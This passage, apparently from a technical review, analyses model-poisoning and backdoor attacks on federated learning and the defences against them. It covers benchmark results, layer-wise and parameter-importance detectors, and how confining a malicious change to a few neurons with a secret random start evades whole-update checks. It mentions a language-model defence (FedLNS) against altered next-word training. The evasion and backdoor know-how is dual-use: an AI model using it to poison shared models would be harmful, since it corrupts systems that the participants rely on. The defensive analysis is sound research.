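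About half of the papers gave all clients data from the same source, which makes malicious updates easier to spot. Only 22% used data that really came from separate people. The others divided an ordinary dataset artificially, and the method of doing this affects the result. One common method sorts clients into as many groups as there are labels and gives everyone in a group similar data. Another draws a separate mix of labels for each client from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. The trimmed mean looked more robust with the first method, and Khan and colleagues recommend the second because real clients differ individually. (Xie and colleagues mostly used the first, so their choice of data probably favoured the defences.)

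Almost 40% of the papers tested only simple attacks, such as random noise or wrong labels, and over 95% left out the strongest attacks available. About 40% also used a training method in which each client takes a single step per round. Federated averaging, which trains for longer on each client, reached higher accuracy with 5% to 20% of the communication, and because it was faster, the attacker had fewer rounds in which to do damage. Slow training exaggerates the threat, so it can make a new defence seem more necessary than it is, while the other three flaws tend to make the defence look better than it is.

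In its original tests on handwritten digits and similar data, FedRecover repaired models about as well as complete retraining. When Khan and colleagues retested it on FEMNIST, retraining reached 82% accuracy and FedRecover 79%. On CIFAR-10, retraining reached 66% and FedRecover 61%. When malicious clients also attacked during the repair, FedRecover's accuracy fell to 75% on FEMNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. It was also sensitive to its settings. In one test, requesting real updates every fifth round instead of every third lowered accuracy from 81% to 74%. In the original tests, FedRecover requested them every tenth round.

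A longer follow-up, *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), reports that researchers still have no guidelines for evaluating defences. Some continue to test in the old way. *TinyGuard* (2026) tests a new detector on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing, with 50 clients, of which 10% to 40% were malicious. It justifies this choice on the grounds that familiar datasets make experiments controlled and allow comparison with earlier work. They do, but those earlier results were too favourable. The paper does at least use heterogeneous data.

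### Comparing defences under the same conditions

Independent benchmarks can remove some of these problems by testing many attacks and defences with the same data and settings. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 combinations. It used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, but divided the data both evenly and unevenly.

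On MNIST, the model's accuracy under poisoning, averaged over all attacks and settings, was 92% with FLTrust, 83% with DnC, 78% with norm clipping, 77% with FLAME and 73% with the median. With plain averaging, which is no defence, it was 62%. The trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did worse than that, scoring between 56% and 59% despite their proofs. On CIFAR-10 these four beat plain averaging by three to seven points, but FLTrust, DnC and the median were still ahead of them.

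Every defence did worse on heterogeneous data. Only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80%, while the next best, DnC and norm clipping, averaged about 66%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for such data. FLTrust had an advantage in these tests because the server's trusted examples came from the same source as the clients' data. Its high rank also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. The 2024 attack wasn't among the 15, and in tests by Xie and colleagues it made a model protected by FLTrust mislabel 89% of photographs.

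Zhang and colleagues disagree with Khan and colleagues, who regard simple attacks as too weak to test a defence. On CIFAR-10, random noise and the 2020 attack each lowered accuracy from 71% to about 50%, averaged over all defences, while one of the 2021 attacks lowered it only to 66%. An attack that has to look like honest training must keep its disturbances small, and several of the 17 defences fail even against large, crude ones. A fair test of a defence therefore needs both simple attacks and attacks disguised as honest training.

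Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for backdoors in *BackFed*, with 10% of clients malicious. They left out FLTrust because they consider it unrealistic for the server to hold clean data. The next table gives the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 in three situations. In the first, the malicious clients attack in a single round with amplified updates. In the other two, they attack whenever the server selects them during 300 rounds. The backdoor responds to a fixed mark in the picture in the second situation, and to a mark the attacker has optimised against the model in the third.

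| Defence | One round, amplified | 300 rounds, fixed mark | 300 rounds, optimised mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 23.3% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0% | 11.3% | 60.8% |

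The trimmed mean does better than Krum in the first situation and worse in the second, so a paper that tested only one of these situations would recommend whichever defence did better there. Robust learning rate, a rule that reverses the direction of suspected malicious changes, has the best figures overall. But these figures are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and under this rule the backdoor reached 100% in at least one round of each 300-round test on CIFAR-10.

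The detectors did little better. Multi-Krum, which was told how many updates were malicious, caught 83% of them and reduced the fixed-mark backdoor's success rate to 12%. FLAME caught 11.5%, and only 4% of the updates it removed were malicious, so it mostly excluded honest clients. All the detectors failed completely against the optimised mark in the table. One detector held the success rate of a second type of optimised mark to 17%, although Dao and colleagues write that such attacks defeat every detector.

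Defences fail against optimised marks partly because these marks can work without malicious updates. Dao and colleagues found that such a mark already worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious client had started to poison the model. It exploited a weakness that comes from ordinary training, and no aggregation rule or detector can remove that weakness by excluding malicious updates.

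Dao and colleagues also found errors in the published code of several attacks. One attack became much weaker once they corrected an impossible range of pixel values, and the tests of another used the same examples for poisoning and for measuring success. A third attack's code contained a faulty copy of a defence, which made the defence worse at detecting the attack. An attack that splits its mark among several clients originally did better than an ordinary fixed mark, but did worse when the server chose clients at random instead of selecting all the attackers together. The version of *BackFed* listed for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference says such faults artificially inflate the attacks' reported performance. Published figures can therefore be too high for defences, because researchers test them against weak attacks, and for attacks, because of faulty code or convenient assumptions.

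Shared software should make such errors easier to find. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) offers a free library of aggregation rules, attacks and ways of dividing data, so that researchers can repeat one another's experiments from a single settings file.

These comparisons all use fairly small models. *BackFed* tests models on tweets and Reddit comments as well as pictures, but Dao and colleagues kept every model below 20 million parameters to suit clients with limited computing power. Large language models have billions of parameters, and clients who fine-tune one together often train only a small added part of it. Both differences change what an honest update looks like, so a defence's rank in these benchmarks is weak evidence of how well it would protect a large language model.

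## Why do changes to a few parameters escape tests of the whole update?

Most of the detectors described so far reduce an update to one or two numbers, such as its length or its angle to other updates. These numbers combine the changes to all the parameters, so an attack on a small part of the model can leave them almost unchanged. The attack can still do harm, because a few parameters can have a large effect on what the model does. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with a Pill*, confined existing attacks to a small part of the model and got past eight defences. They report increases in the error rate of up to seven times, and of more than two times on average.

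### Some parameters matter far more than others

Suppose two neurons feed into a model's score for "tumour", one with a weight of 3 and the other with a weight of 0.01. If both neurons are active, raising either one's bias by 0.1 raises its output by 0.1. The score then rises by 0.3 for the first neuron and by 0.001 for the second, although both updates have the same length.

Pruning gives an idea of how unequal parameters are in real networks. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin showed that some small image networks could lose 80% to 90% of their parameters and still train to about the same accuracy, as long as the right ones remained and started from their original values. Han, Park and colleagues built a defence on this research in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023). In *FL-Defender* (2022), Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer point out that the many redundant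 parameters make good and bad updates similar in length and direction.

A server can account for these differences by measuring how an update changes the neurons' outputs. For a small update Δ, the change in the outputs is approximately J·Δ, where J lists how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The server then uses the squared length of J·Δ instead of the squared length of Δ. In the example above, if the output is the score, J contains 3 for one bias and 0.01 for the other. *FedNIA* (2025) uses this reasoning to justify a detector that adds controlled noise to the inputs and compares how the neurons in each client's model respond. The detector assumes that most clients are honest and that their models respond more consistently than poisoned ones.

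### How a local change disappears in the total

A simplified example shows how changes to a few entries can be hidden in a single total. An honest update has 100,000 entries, each of which differs from the honest average by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A malicious client's update has the same number of entries and the same noise, but 200 of its entries are also shifted by 2. The server subtracts the honest average from each entry, squares the differences and adds them up.

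The square of an honest entry averages 1 and has a variance of 2, so the sum of 100,000 such squares averages 100,000 with a standard deviation of √200,000, or about 447. The shift adds 200 · 2² = 800 to this sum on average.

| Entries in the total | Honest average | Honest standard deviation | Rise caused by the shift | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 100,000 | 447 | 800 | 1.8 |
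| Only the 200 shifted ones | 200 | 20 | 800 | 40 |

If the server excluded every update whose total was more than three standard deviations above average, it would catch about one malicious update in nine. It would catch nearly all of them if it totalled only the 200 entries the attacker changed, but it would have to know which entries those were.

In general, if an attacker shifts m of d entries by δ standard deviations, the rise is

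mδ²/√(2d) for the whole update, and mδ²/√(2m) for the shifted entries alone

The second figure is √(d/m) times the first. This ratio is 22 in the example. In the digit-reading network, it would be 23 for a neuron in the 512-neuron layer and 253 for a channel in the first layer.

The angle is no more useful than the length for detecting the shift. The shift turns the malicious client's list of differences from the honest average by about 5 degrees, but any two honest lists are already roughly 90 degrees apart. *FedSurrogate* (2026) likewise describes how detectors that compare directions can miss a backdoor in entries that are normally small, because the overall direction of the update hardly changes.

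In real updates, noise is correlated across entries. For instance, clients that train on more data than others have updates in which all the entries are larger. If honest updates varied in length by 5% for this reason, the rise in the whole update's total would fall from 1.8 standard deviations to 0.08, while the rise for the 200 entries alone would fall only from 40 to 28. A local measurement therefore has an even greater advantage when clients differ in this way, though it would lose some of that advantage if honest clients with unusual data changed the same few neurons.

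### Inspecting one layer

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer look only at the final layer, which has one neuron for each possible label. In training, the error signal for each of these neurons is

error signal = probability the model gives the label − 1 if the label is correct, or − 0 if it isn't

Suppose the model gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". An honest client gets signals of −0.3 for "dog" and +0.2 for "cat". A malicious client that has relabelled the picture "cat" gets +0.7 and −0.8, so its training pushes both neurons the opposite way. Its signals for the other labels match those of honest clients, and in earlier layers the difference mixes with many unrelated changes.

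The detector FL-Defender calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of clients' final-layer gradients and compresses each client's row of similarities to a vector of two numbers. It then scores each client by how closely its vector's direction matches that of the group's median, and adds up the scores over the rounds. It gives the quarter of clients with the lowest totals a weight of zero. With 20 hospitals, five have no influence on the model, even if nobody is attacking.

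Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer tested FL-Defender on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, where four of the 20 clients were malicious and relabelled dogs as cats. Under plain averaging, the model labelled 29.6% of dogs as cats, up from 14.9% without an attack. FL-Defender reduced this to 16.6%, while Multi-Krum, which compares whole updates, raised it to 51.5%. But on the same kind of data, every method they tested did poorly against a backdoor, though FL-Defender did best. A backdoor attacker also trains on correctly labelled pictures, which partly cancels the unusual signals in the final layer.

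More recent detectors differ mainly in which layers they examine. *STAR-FL* (2026) also uses the final layer, because it is small and reflects what the whole model has learned to do. It groups clients by their final-layer updates, then checks how similar the members of each group are, since the smaller group isn't always the malicious one. FedSurrogate chooses which layers to examine each round, based on where the directions of clients' updates diverge most informatively.

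*FedLNS* (2026), a defence for language models, examines only the parameters of layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals passing through the network. In the smallest version of GPT-2, these make up 38,400 of about 124 million parameters. The defence targets an attack that replaces the correct next words in a client's training text with wrong ones. If the clients' layer-normalisation parameters fall into two groups, the server keeps the group that deviates less. The method doesn't require the number of malicious clients as an input.

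Inspecting one layer works if poisoning leaves traces in that layer. Poisoning usually leaves them when a malicious client trains normally on altered data, because training adjusts all the layers together. But an attacker who edits the update directly can change one layer and leave the others alone. If the altered set (the small group of neurons the attacker limits the change to) is in an earlier layer, a detector that inspects only the final layer could miss it.

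### Comparing the most and least important parameters

Han and colleagues look for telltale parameters throughout the model. They calculate the importance of parameter k for a client as

importance[k] = |change in parameter k during the client's training × its value afterwards|

Han and colleagues give a parameter a high score if it is large and the client's training changes it a lot. In their experiments, honest training mostly reshuffled the parameters in the middle of this ranking. The top and bottom stayed much the same from client to client, even when the data were heterogeneous. Poisoned training changed both the top and the bottom more. They suggest that attacks change the parameters that matter most and also make use of idle ones.

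The FedCPA defence lists the most important 1% and the least important 1% of parameters for each client. It compares clients by how many parameters their lists have in common and how similarly they rank the shared ones. It also compares each client with the previous global model, in case most of the clients in a round are malicious. It then gives less weight to clients with unusual lists.

The tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and ten took part in each round. The next table shows the results for a backdoor on CIFAR-10 at two proportions of poisoned examples in the malicious clients' data.

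| Defence | Backdoor success, lower proportion | Backdoor success, higher proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Median | 77.8% | 70.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 63.8% | 40.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.4% | 19.0% |
| FedCPA | 21.9% | 12.5% |

FedCPA did best in both cases, though at the lower proportion the backdoor still worked on more than a fifth of marked images. Overall accuracy with FedCPA at that proportion was 68.8%, compared with 72.1% under plain averaging. The least important parameters were more useful evidence than the most important ones. Ignoring the least important parameters raised the backdoor's success rate at the higher proportion from 12.5% to 36.8%, while ignoring the most important ones raised it only to 18.9%.

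How well the defence works depends on the length of the lists. The backdoor worked on 15.6% of marked images when the lists held 2% of parameters, on 51.6% when they held 5%, and on 63.4% when they held 0.5%. The result at 0.5% is worse than with no defence. Han and colleagues explain that short lists contain too little evidence, while long ones include differences that arise because clients hold different data.

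FedCPA also has a smaller version of the averaging problem. Its test network has about 11 million parameters, and each list contains about 110,000 of them. If an attack replaced 200 of the parameters in a list, 99.6% of the parameters in either the old or new list would still be in both. Honest clients' lists probably differ by more than that. FedCPA's results are therefore good evidence that it works against ordinary backdoor training, which affects the whole model, but weaker evidence that it works against a change to a few neurons.

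### Learning which parameters do harm

A server that has some clean examples can test each parameter by its effect. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SkyMask*, who are a different group from the developers of RECESS, give every parameter of every client's model an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. The server combines the models by a weighted average, with the masks as weights:

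combined[k] = (mask₁[k]·model₁[k] + … + mask_n[k]·model_n[k]) / (mask₁[k] + … + mask_n[k])

It keeps the clients' models fixed and trains the masks to maximise the combined model's accuracy on the clean examples. Suppose three clients send 0.2, 0.3 and 5 for one parameter. With equal masks, the combined value is 1.83. If this value causes errors, training lowers the third mask. With masks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the combined value falls to 0.5.

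After training, the server rounds every value in the masks to 0 or 1 and groups clients with similar masks. It also trains its own model on the clean examples and gives that model a mask. The server assumes that clients grouped with its model are honest, and averages their updates as usual. Because the server uses its own model to identify the honest group, SkyMask doesn't need an honest majority. It still worked on Fashion-MNIST when 80% of clients were malicious.

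In the main tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the server had 100 clean examples. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 77% accuracy without an attack, and SkyMask reached 76% or 77% under each of the seven attacks. Under the 2020 attack designed for the trimmed mean, accuracy was 19% with the trimmed mean as the defence and 68% with FLTrust. A backdoor whose mark was split among several clients succeeded 88% of the time against FLTrust and 10% of the time against SkyMask. SkyMask's worst result in identifying malicious clients was against relabelled data, where it excluded 4.7% of honest clients and missed 2.6% of malicious ones.

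These are the best results of any defence in this group, but the test conditions were favourable. The data were only moderately heterogeneous, and Khan and colleagues found that the method used to divide them makes defences look better. The clean examples also resembled the clients' data, as in the tests of FLTrust.

Masks might not catch a backdoor in a few neurons, for two reasons. First, they learn only from clean examples, so they get no signal from a change that affects only marked inputs. SkyMask did stop the two backdoors in its tests, presumably because the malicious models also differed from honest ones on ordinary inputs. Second, after training, the server compresses each client's mask to a few features before grouping the clients. This compression could lose a few hundred unusual entries among hundreds of thousands, even if the masks had identified them correctly.

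### Applying only the largest changes

The server can also hold back most of the combined update. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) clip each client's update and average the results. The server then applies only the k largest entries of the average to the global model and saves the rest to add to the next round's average. For a network with seven million parameters, they set k to 1,000.

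Panda and colleagues reason that attackers want to change different parameters than most honest clients do. A malicious entry has to be large to get into the top 1,000, but clipping keeps it small.

In one simulation, each of 100,000 devices had pictures of only one class. Two per cent of the devices were malicious and sent identical updates to make the model mislabel 500 chosen pictures. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on all 500 when clipping was the only defence. Bulyan reduced the success rate to 36.2% and SparseFed reduced it to 4.6%. On the harder CIFAR-100, SparseFed reduced it to 23%.

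*SparseFed* claims in its introduction that accuracy falls by no more than 1%, but its results without an attack show a larger loss. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 79.8% with k at 1,000, and to 87.0% with k at 50,000. Clipping alone lowered accuracy by two points.

The theory behind SparseFed concerns how errors spread. A small malicious change in one round alters the honest updates in the next, and so on. Panda and colleagues prove that the final poisoned and clean models differ by at most

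Λ · (1 + w·c)^Λ · (ρ + 2γ)

Here Λ is the sum of the step sizes over all rounds, c measures how strongly a change in the model affects each entry of later updates, ρ is the limit on the malicious contribution in a round, and γ is the limit on what the server leaves out. Without sparsification, γ is zero and w is the number of parameters; sparsification reduces w to 2k. For a single-layer network with seven million parameters, c is 1/4, so sparsification reduces the expression in brackets from about 1.75 million to 501. Both values are too large to give a useful guarantee when raised to a power, but the reduction shows why changing fewer parameters at a time should help.

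Concentrating the change in a few parameters may weaken this defence. An update of length 5 has entries of about 0.002 if it is spread evenly over seven million parameters, and about 0.35 if it is confined to 200 of them. Clipping affects both updates equally because they have the same length, but selecting the largest entries favours the concentrated one. Whether that update gets through depends on how large the honest entries are. The server also carries over entries that were too small to be selected in one round, so an attacker who keeps pushing the same parameters could eventually get them into the top 1,000 if honest clients don't counteract the change.

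### What close inspection costs

Checking individual parameters may be practical even when a model has millions of them, because the server already has to read every entry of every update to average them. The coordinate-wise median, one of the oldest robust rules, also processes every parameter. Even so, some defences examine less of the update to reduce computation. FedLNS avoids whole updates partly because the work grows with the size of the model, and STAR-FL uses the final layer partly to save computation.

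The table shows roughly how many operations each method needs for one round with 100 clients and the digit-reading network. These numbers were calculated from how each method works and leave out constant factors.

| Method | What the server does | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds up every entry | 170 million |
| Median | Finds the middle value for each parameter | 170 million |
| Trimmed mean | Sorts the values for each parameter | 1.1 billion |
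| Krum | Compares 4,950 pairs of whole updates | 8.2 billion |
| FL-Defender | Compares 4,950 pairs of final layers | 25 million, plus averaging |
| FedCPA | Ranks each client's parameters by importance | 3.4 billion |
| SkyMask | Trains a mask for every entry | 170 million per training step, plus the training itself |
| SparseFed | Averages, then finds the largest entries | 170 million |

Krum needs about seven times as many operations as the trimmed mean, although it judges updates only as a whole. When Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer timed the defences, FL-Defender and FoolsGold, which look only at the final layer, generally took the least server time. Yan and colleagues estimate that SkyMask's extra work equals several steps of ordinary training, and that it needs about twice as much memory as other methods.

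That memory is manageable for small models. For the digit-reading network and 100 clients, the masks take up about 0.7 GB at four bytes per number. For a language model with seven billion parameters, they would take up 2.8 TB, unless the clients trained only a small added part. SparseFed's drawback is that clients still have to send complete updates, even though the server applies only a tiny part of them. Panda and colleagues suggest a compressed version to reduce the amount of data sent.

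Close inspection takes much more work under secure aggregation, because clients would have to prove facts about the entries of their hidden updates, as in RoFL. SparseFed largely avoids this problem, since it needs only the sum of the updates and a proof that each update's norm is within a limit.

The computation needed to check every parameter therefore doesn't explain why changes to a few parameters escape when the server can see the updates. The median visits every parameter, yet in the tests by Han and colleagues it made the backdoor more successful than plain averaging did. The median considers each parameter separately, and a shift of two standard deviations isn't unusual for a single entry. In the example with 100,000 entries, about 4,550 honest ones are at least that far from the average by chance. The 200 shifted entries stand out only when the server adds them up.

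While calculating an update's length, the server could keep a subtotal of the squared parameter changes for each neuron with almost no extra computation. The digit-reading network has 618 neurons and channels, so the server would keep 618 subtotals per client instead of one total. The computation becomes too large only if the server tests every possible combination of neurons, because it doesn't know which ones the attacker has chosen.

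## Why is a secret random start thought to defeat defenders, and can it be guessed?

The attacker picks one group of neurons, the altered set, and aims the harmful change at it. There are far too many possible groups for a server to check. The smaller of the two main networks that Guo and colleagues attacked has only 190 neurons and channels, but these can form about 13 million billion groups of ten.

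The attacker draws the first neuron of this set at random and keeps it secret. Guo and colleagues write in an appendix that defences "can hardly guess it without any prior knowledge". If they are right, a defender can't narrow the search and has to go back to measuring whole updates, which dilutes a local change.

But the secret neuron always comes from the first layer, which has 30 channels in one network and 48 in the other. That neuron and the global model determine the rest of the set through a rule that Guo and colleagues have published. A defender who knows the rule therefore has 30 or 48 possible sets to check, depending on the network.

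### Why the attacker avoids the most influential neurons

Research on pruning suggests that parameters with large values usually dominate a model's behaviour. An attacker who wants the greatest effect from the fewest changes would therefore choose the most influential neurons in the whole network. However, the server has the same global model, so it could rank the neurons in the same way and know where changes are likely before any update arrives. Guo and colleagues expect that a pruning method could then easily expose the attack.

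A random start is meant to avoid this problem. The neurons selected from it matter a lot given that starting point, but they probably aren't the best set overall. This makes the attack somewhat weaker, but the server can no longer use its ranking to tell where the change will be. The last step of the argument is that a defender who can't predict the location can't use it.

Guo and colleagues also say that their shortcut saves computation. Finding the best set in a large model takes a lot of computation, whereas the shortcut takes much less than one round of a client's ordinary training. An attacker might therefore use it even if the random start gave no protection.

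### Would pruning really expose the best set?

Guo and colleagues cite two earlier methods to support this claim, but they didn't test a pruning-based detector themselves. Neither method quite fits their argument. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) proposes pruning dormant neurons, which are closer to the least influential neurons than the most influential. In its tests on handwritten digits, pruning alone wasn't enough, and its success depended on which digit the attacker wanted the model to misread and as what. A further step, which adjusts extreme weights, is closer to a search for influential parameters and could weaken backdoors by itself when the network was simple enough.

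The other method, in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (2020), protects clients' privacy by making it harder to reconstruct their data from their updates. It doesn't detect poisoning.

The claim is still plausible, because other defences have worked better by focusing on important parameters. FedCPA, which compares the most and least important parameters of each client, stopped ordinary backdoors better than defences that treat all parameters alike. *FL-OA*, a defence from August 2026, reports a similar advantage. In a test on CIFAR-100 with seven honest devices and three malicious ones, similarity scores separated the two groups better when the server used only the most important parameters.

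However, FL-OA's measure of importance depends on the updates. Malicious updates score highly because some of their entries are large and differ from most clients' entries, so the server doesn't have to predict where the change will be. LD-SFL, a detector described in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), doesn't need that prediction either, because it picks out the neurons that each update has changed most. A defender without a prior can therefore still use the location of a change if the update reveals it.

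### How much the secret is worth

Security engineers measure secrets in bits. A choice among N equally likely options is worth

bits = log₂ N

The secret start has 4.9 bits of entropy with 30 channels and 5.6 with 48. By comparison, a random letter of the alphabet has 4.7 bits and a random four-digit PIN has 13.3. Guo and colleagues also tested VGG-11, a larger image network. Its standard version has 64 channels in the first layer, which gives 6 bits. Doubling the number of channels adds only one bit.

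A single guess at the start has only a 1 in 30 or 1 in 48 chance of being right, but the server can work out the set that belongs to every possible start. The smaller network has about 140,000 parameters, and working out one set means reading each of them at most once. Thirty sets therefore take at most about 4.2 million readings, fewer than the seven million already needed to average the updates of 50 clients.

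### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key should need to stay secret, because users can replace a key more easily than a whole system. Cryptographers still follow this principle. They choose keys from so many possible values, typically at least 2¹²⁸, that nobody could try them all.

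In model poisoning, the attacker holds the secret and the defender tries to discover it. The rule for choosing the altered set is like a cipher, and the start is like its key. Guo and colleagues have released the rule and their code, so a defender can look up how the set follows from the start. Only the start remains secret, and it has 30 or 48 possible values, too few to provide much secrecy by Kerckhoffs's standard.

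The comparison is imperfect. A codebreaker who tries the right key sees a readable message and knows the search is over, but a server that tests the right set only gets a score, which an honest client with unusual data might also reach.

The enemy doesn't always know the system, although Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that it does. An attacker could use a different, unpublished rule, and the server's list would then contain the wrong sets. The server can add candidates only for the rules it knows about.

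Some defenders also rely on secrets. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026), which deals with federated learning without a central server, proposes an active audit that hides its exact test parameters from the attacker, and claims that this makes targeted evasion practically impossible. By the same reasoning, the claim can hold only if the hidden parameters have too many possible values for an attacker to prepare for all of them.

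### The price of testing every candidate

Testing more candidate sets makes the server more likely to flag an honest client by mistake, so it must require stronger evidence from each test. The calculation below combines channel counts from Guo and colleagues with the Bonferroni correction, a standard way of allowing for many tests. Guo and colleagues did not do this calculation themselves.

Suppose the server scores every client on every candidate set, for instance by adding up the squared differences from the honest average within that set. It expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above the honest average, and it accepts a 5% chance per round of accusing any honest client. The Bonferroni correction divides this 5% equally among the scores:

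allowed error per score = 5% / (number of clients × number of candidate sets)

With 50 clients and one known set, the server calculates 50 scores and allows a 0.1% chance of error for each. If the scores are normally distributed, this puts the threshold at 3.1 standard deviations. With 30 candidate sets, the server calculates 1,500 scores, so the allowed chance of error for each falls to 0.0033% and the threshold rises to 4.0 standard deviations.

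The last column of the table gives the shift per entry, in standard deviations, that the server would detect about half the time. It uses the earlier example, in which the attacker shifts 200 of the update's 100,000 entries.

| What the server tests | Scores per round | Threshold | Shift detected half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole updates | 50 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| The right set, known in advance | 50 | 3.1 | 0.56 |
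| 30 candidate sets | 1,500 | 4.0 | 0.63 |
| 48 candidate sets | 2,400 | 4.1 | 0.64 |
| 30,000 candidate sets | 1.5 million | 5.4 | 0.73 |

In this example, keeping the start secret among 30 channels lets the attacker make each change about 14% larger for the same risk of detection. If the server tested only whole updates, the changes could be more than four times as large as with 30 channels. The attacker therefore gains much more if the server doesn't look at local changes than from keeping the start secret.

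The Bonferroni correction may raise the threshold more than necessary because it doesn't account for overlap between candidate sets. Sets that begin in different channels may share neurons in later layers, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together.

The list can also grow much longer than 30 or 48. The attack's six variants differ in when the attacker recomputes the set during training. If the attacker keeps an old set while the global model changes, the server also has to consider sets based on earlier global models, which it can do if it has kept copies of them. After 1,000 rounds, 30 starts would give up to 30,000 candidates, as in the last row of the table.

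In some variants, different parts of the set can date from different rounds. This could produce up to 30 million candidates and a threshold of 6.5. The server would then have to calculate 1.5 billion scores per round, so computing time would become a problem well before the threshold did.

### Difficulties with real updates

Nobody has shown that listing candidates works in practice. The calculation assumes that honest scores follow a normal distribution, in which about one score in 30,000 exceeds 4.0 standard deviations. Clients with heterogeneous data probably produce extreme scores much more often, and the server may have too few honest scores to estimate that rate. The server also has to estimate the honest average from a group that includes malicious clients.

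The attacker keeps the same start throughout training, so the server could combine evidence from many rounds. A set that stood out by one standard deviation in each round would stand out by four after 16 rounds, if the set stayed the same and honest scores varied independently between rounds. But a hospital with unusual patients is unusual in every round, so its score would build up in the same way. The rule favours influential neurons, which such a hospital may have good reason to change.

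The 5% error level also applies to each round separately, so over 1,000 rounds the server would accuse an honest client in about 50 of them. To keep the chance of any false accusation at 5% throughout training, it would need a threshold of 5.4 with 30 candidates, compared with 4.8 if it knew the set.

A final difficulty is that the change may be small even within the set. Guo and colleagues argue that influential neurons spread the effect through the network, so the attacker needs to change each weight only a little. They measured the distance and direction of whole updates to assess how well the attack stays hidden. These measurements don't show how much the changes stand out from honest clients' changes to the same neurons, which a defender would need to know.

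### What the attack achieved

Guo and colleagues ran four existing attacks meant to raise the model's general error rate, each in its original form and in an enhanced form that uses an altered set. In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious, and the attacker didn't know the server's aggregation rule. They ran each test five times.

The table shows the percentage of Fashion-MNIST pictures that the model mislabelled when the data was split evenly among 50 clients. It covers sign-flipping, the crudest of the four attacks, and the 2020 attack designed for the trimmed mean.

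| Defence | No attack | Sign-flipping, original | Sign-flipping, enhanced | 2020 attack, original | 2020 attack, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.9 | 94.3 | 66.7 | 24.3 | 61.8 |
| FLTrust | 10.7 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 57.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 10.5 | 10.8 | 76.4 | 13.9 | 63.8 |
| Bulyan | 10.5 | 12.6 | 37.9 | 14.6 | 28.4 |
| Median | 12.3 | 13.6 | 52.3 | 17.4 | 45.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 10.6 | 11.6 | 31.4 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
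| FLDetector | 11.5 | 11.8 | 64.6 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

The sevenfold increase that Guo and colleagues mention matches the result for sign-flipping under Multi-Krum, where the error rate rose from 10.8% to 76.4%. Under plain averaging, the enhanced version did less damage than the original, because an attacker has no reason to hold back when the server has no defence. FLTrust still stopped one of the two enhanced attacks, and FLDetector stopped the other.

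On MNIST, the enhancement sometimes made a strong attack weaker. Against the Bulyan defence, the original version of one 2021 attack raised the error rate to 73.1%, while the enhanced version raised it to only 27.3%. But on CIFAR-10, the enhanced attacks did more damage than the originals in 71 of 72 cases.

Even there, the defences differed a lot. With enhanced attacks on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 88% to 92% under Multi-Krum but only 51% to 58% under DnC, which looks for the direction in which updates differ most. DnC's result is still poor, but neither defence had any information about the start, so lacking that information did not leave all defences equally exposed.

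The gap was smaller on VGG-11, with CIFAR-10 data split evenly among 30 clients. Three enhanced attacks produced error rates of 41% to 43% under DnC, compared with 32% without an attack. Under Multi-Krum, the rates were 50% to 60%, compared with 34% without an attack. The median and the trimmed mean did about as well as DnC.

The attack might be weaker in use than in the tests, for two reasons. Guo and colleagues ran all six variants and reported the most effective one, but a real attacker can't repeat the whole training to find out which works best. The attack's effect also depended on the share of malicious clients. In a phone-like simulation with evenly split Fashion-MNIST data, the enhancement raised the error rate by an average of 28 percentage points when 20% of clients were malicious, but by only eight when 10% were.

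### A defence designed with knowledge of the attack

Guo and colleagues also tested the original and enhanced attacks against a defender who, in their words, has "full knowledge of our pipeline and implementation". They designed the defence themselves. It is called DSTrust and is a modified version of FLTrust. As before, s is an update that the server computes from its own clean examples, and x_i is the update from client i:

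trust(i) = max(0, cos(x_i, s) / ‖x_i − s‖)

An update gets a high score if it points in nearly the same direction as the server's update and is close to it. Both measures apply to the whole update. DSTrust doesn't use the published rule to list candidate sets, and it doesn't search for the start.

The next table shows the percentage of Fashion-MNIST pictures that the model mislabelled under DSTrust, again with 20% malicious clients.

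| Attack | Even data, original | Even data, enhanced | Heterogeneous data, original | Heterogeneous data, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | – | 11.6 | – |
| Sign-flipping | 11.1 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| 2020 attack on the trimmed mean | 10.9 | 62.9 | 11.5 | 63.0 |
| 2020 attack on Krum | 11.1 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
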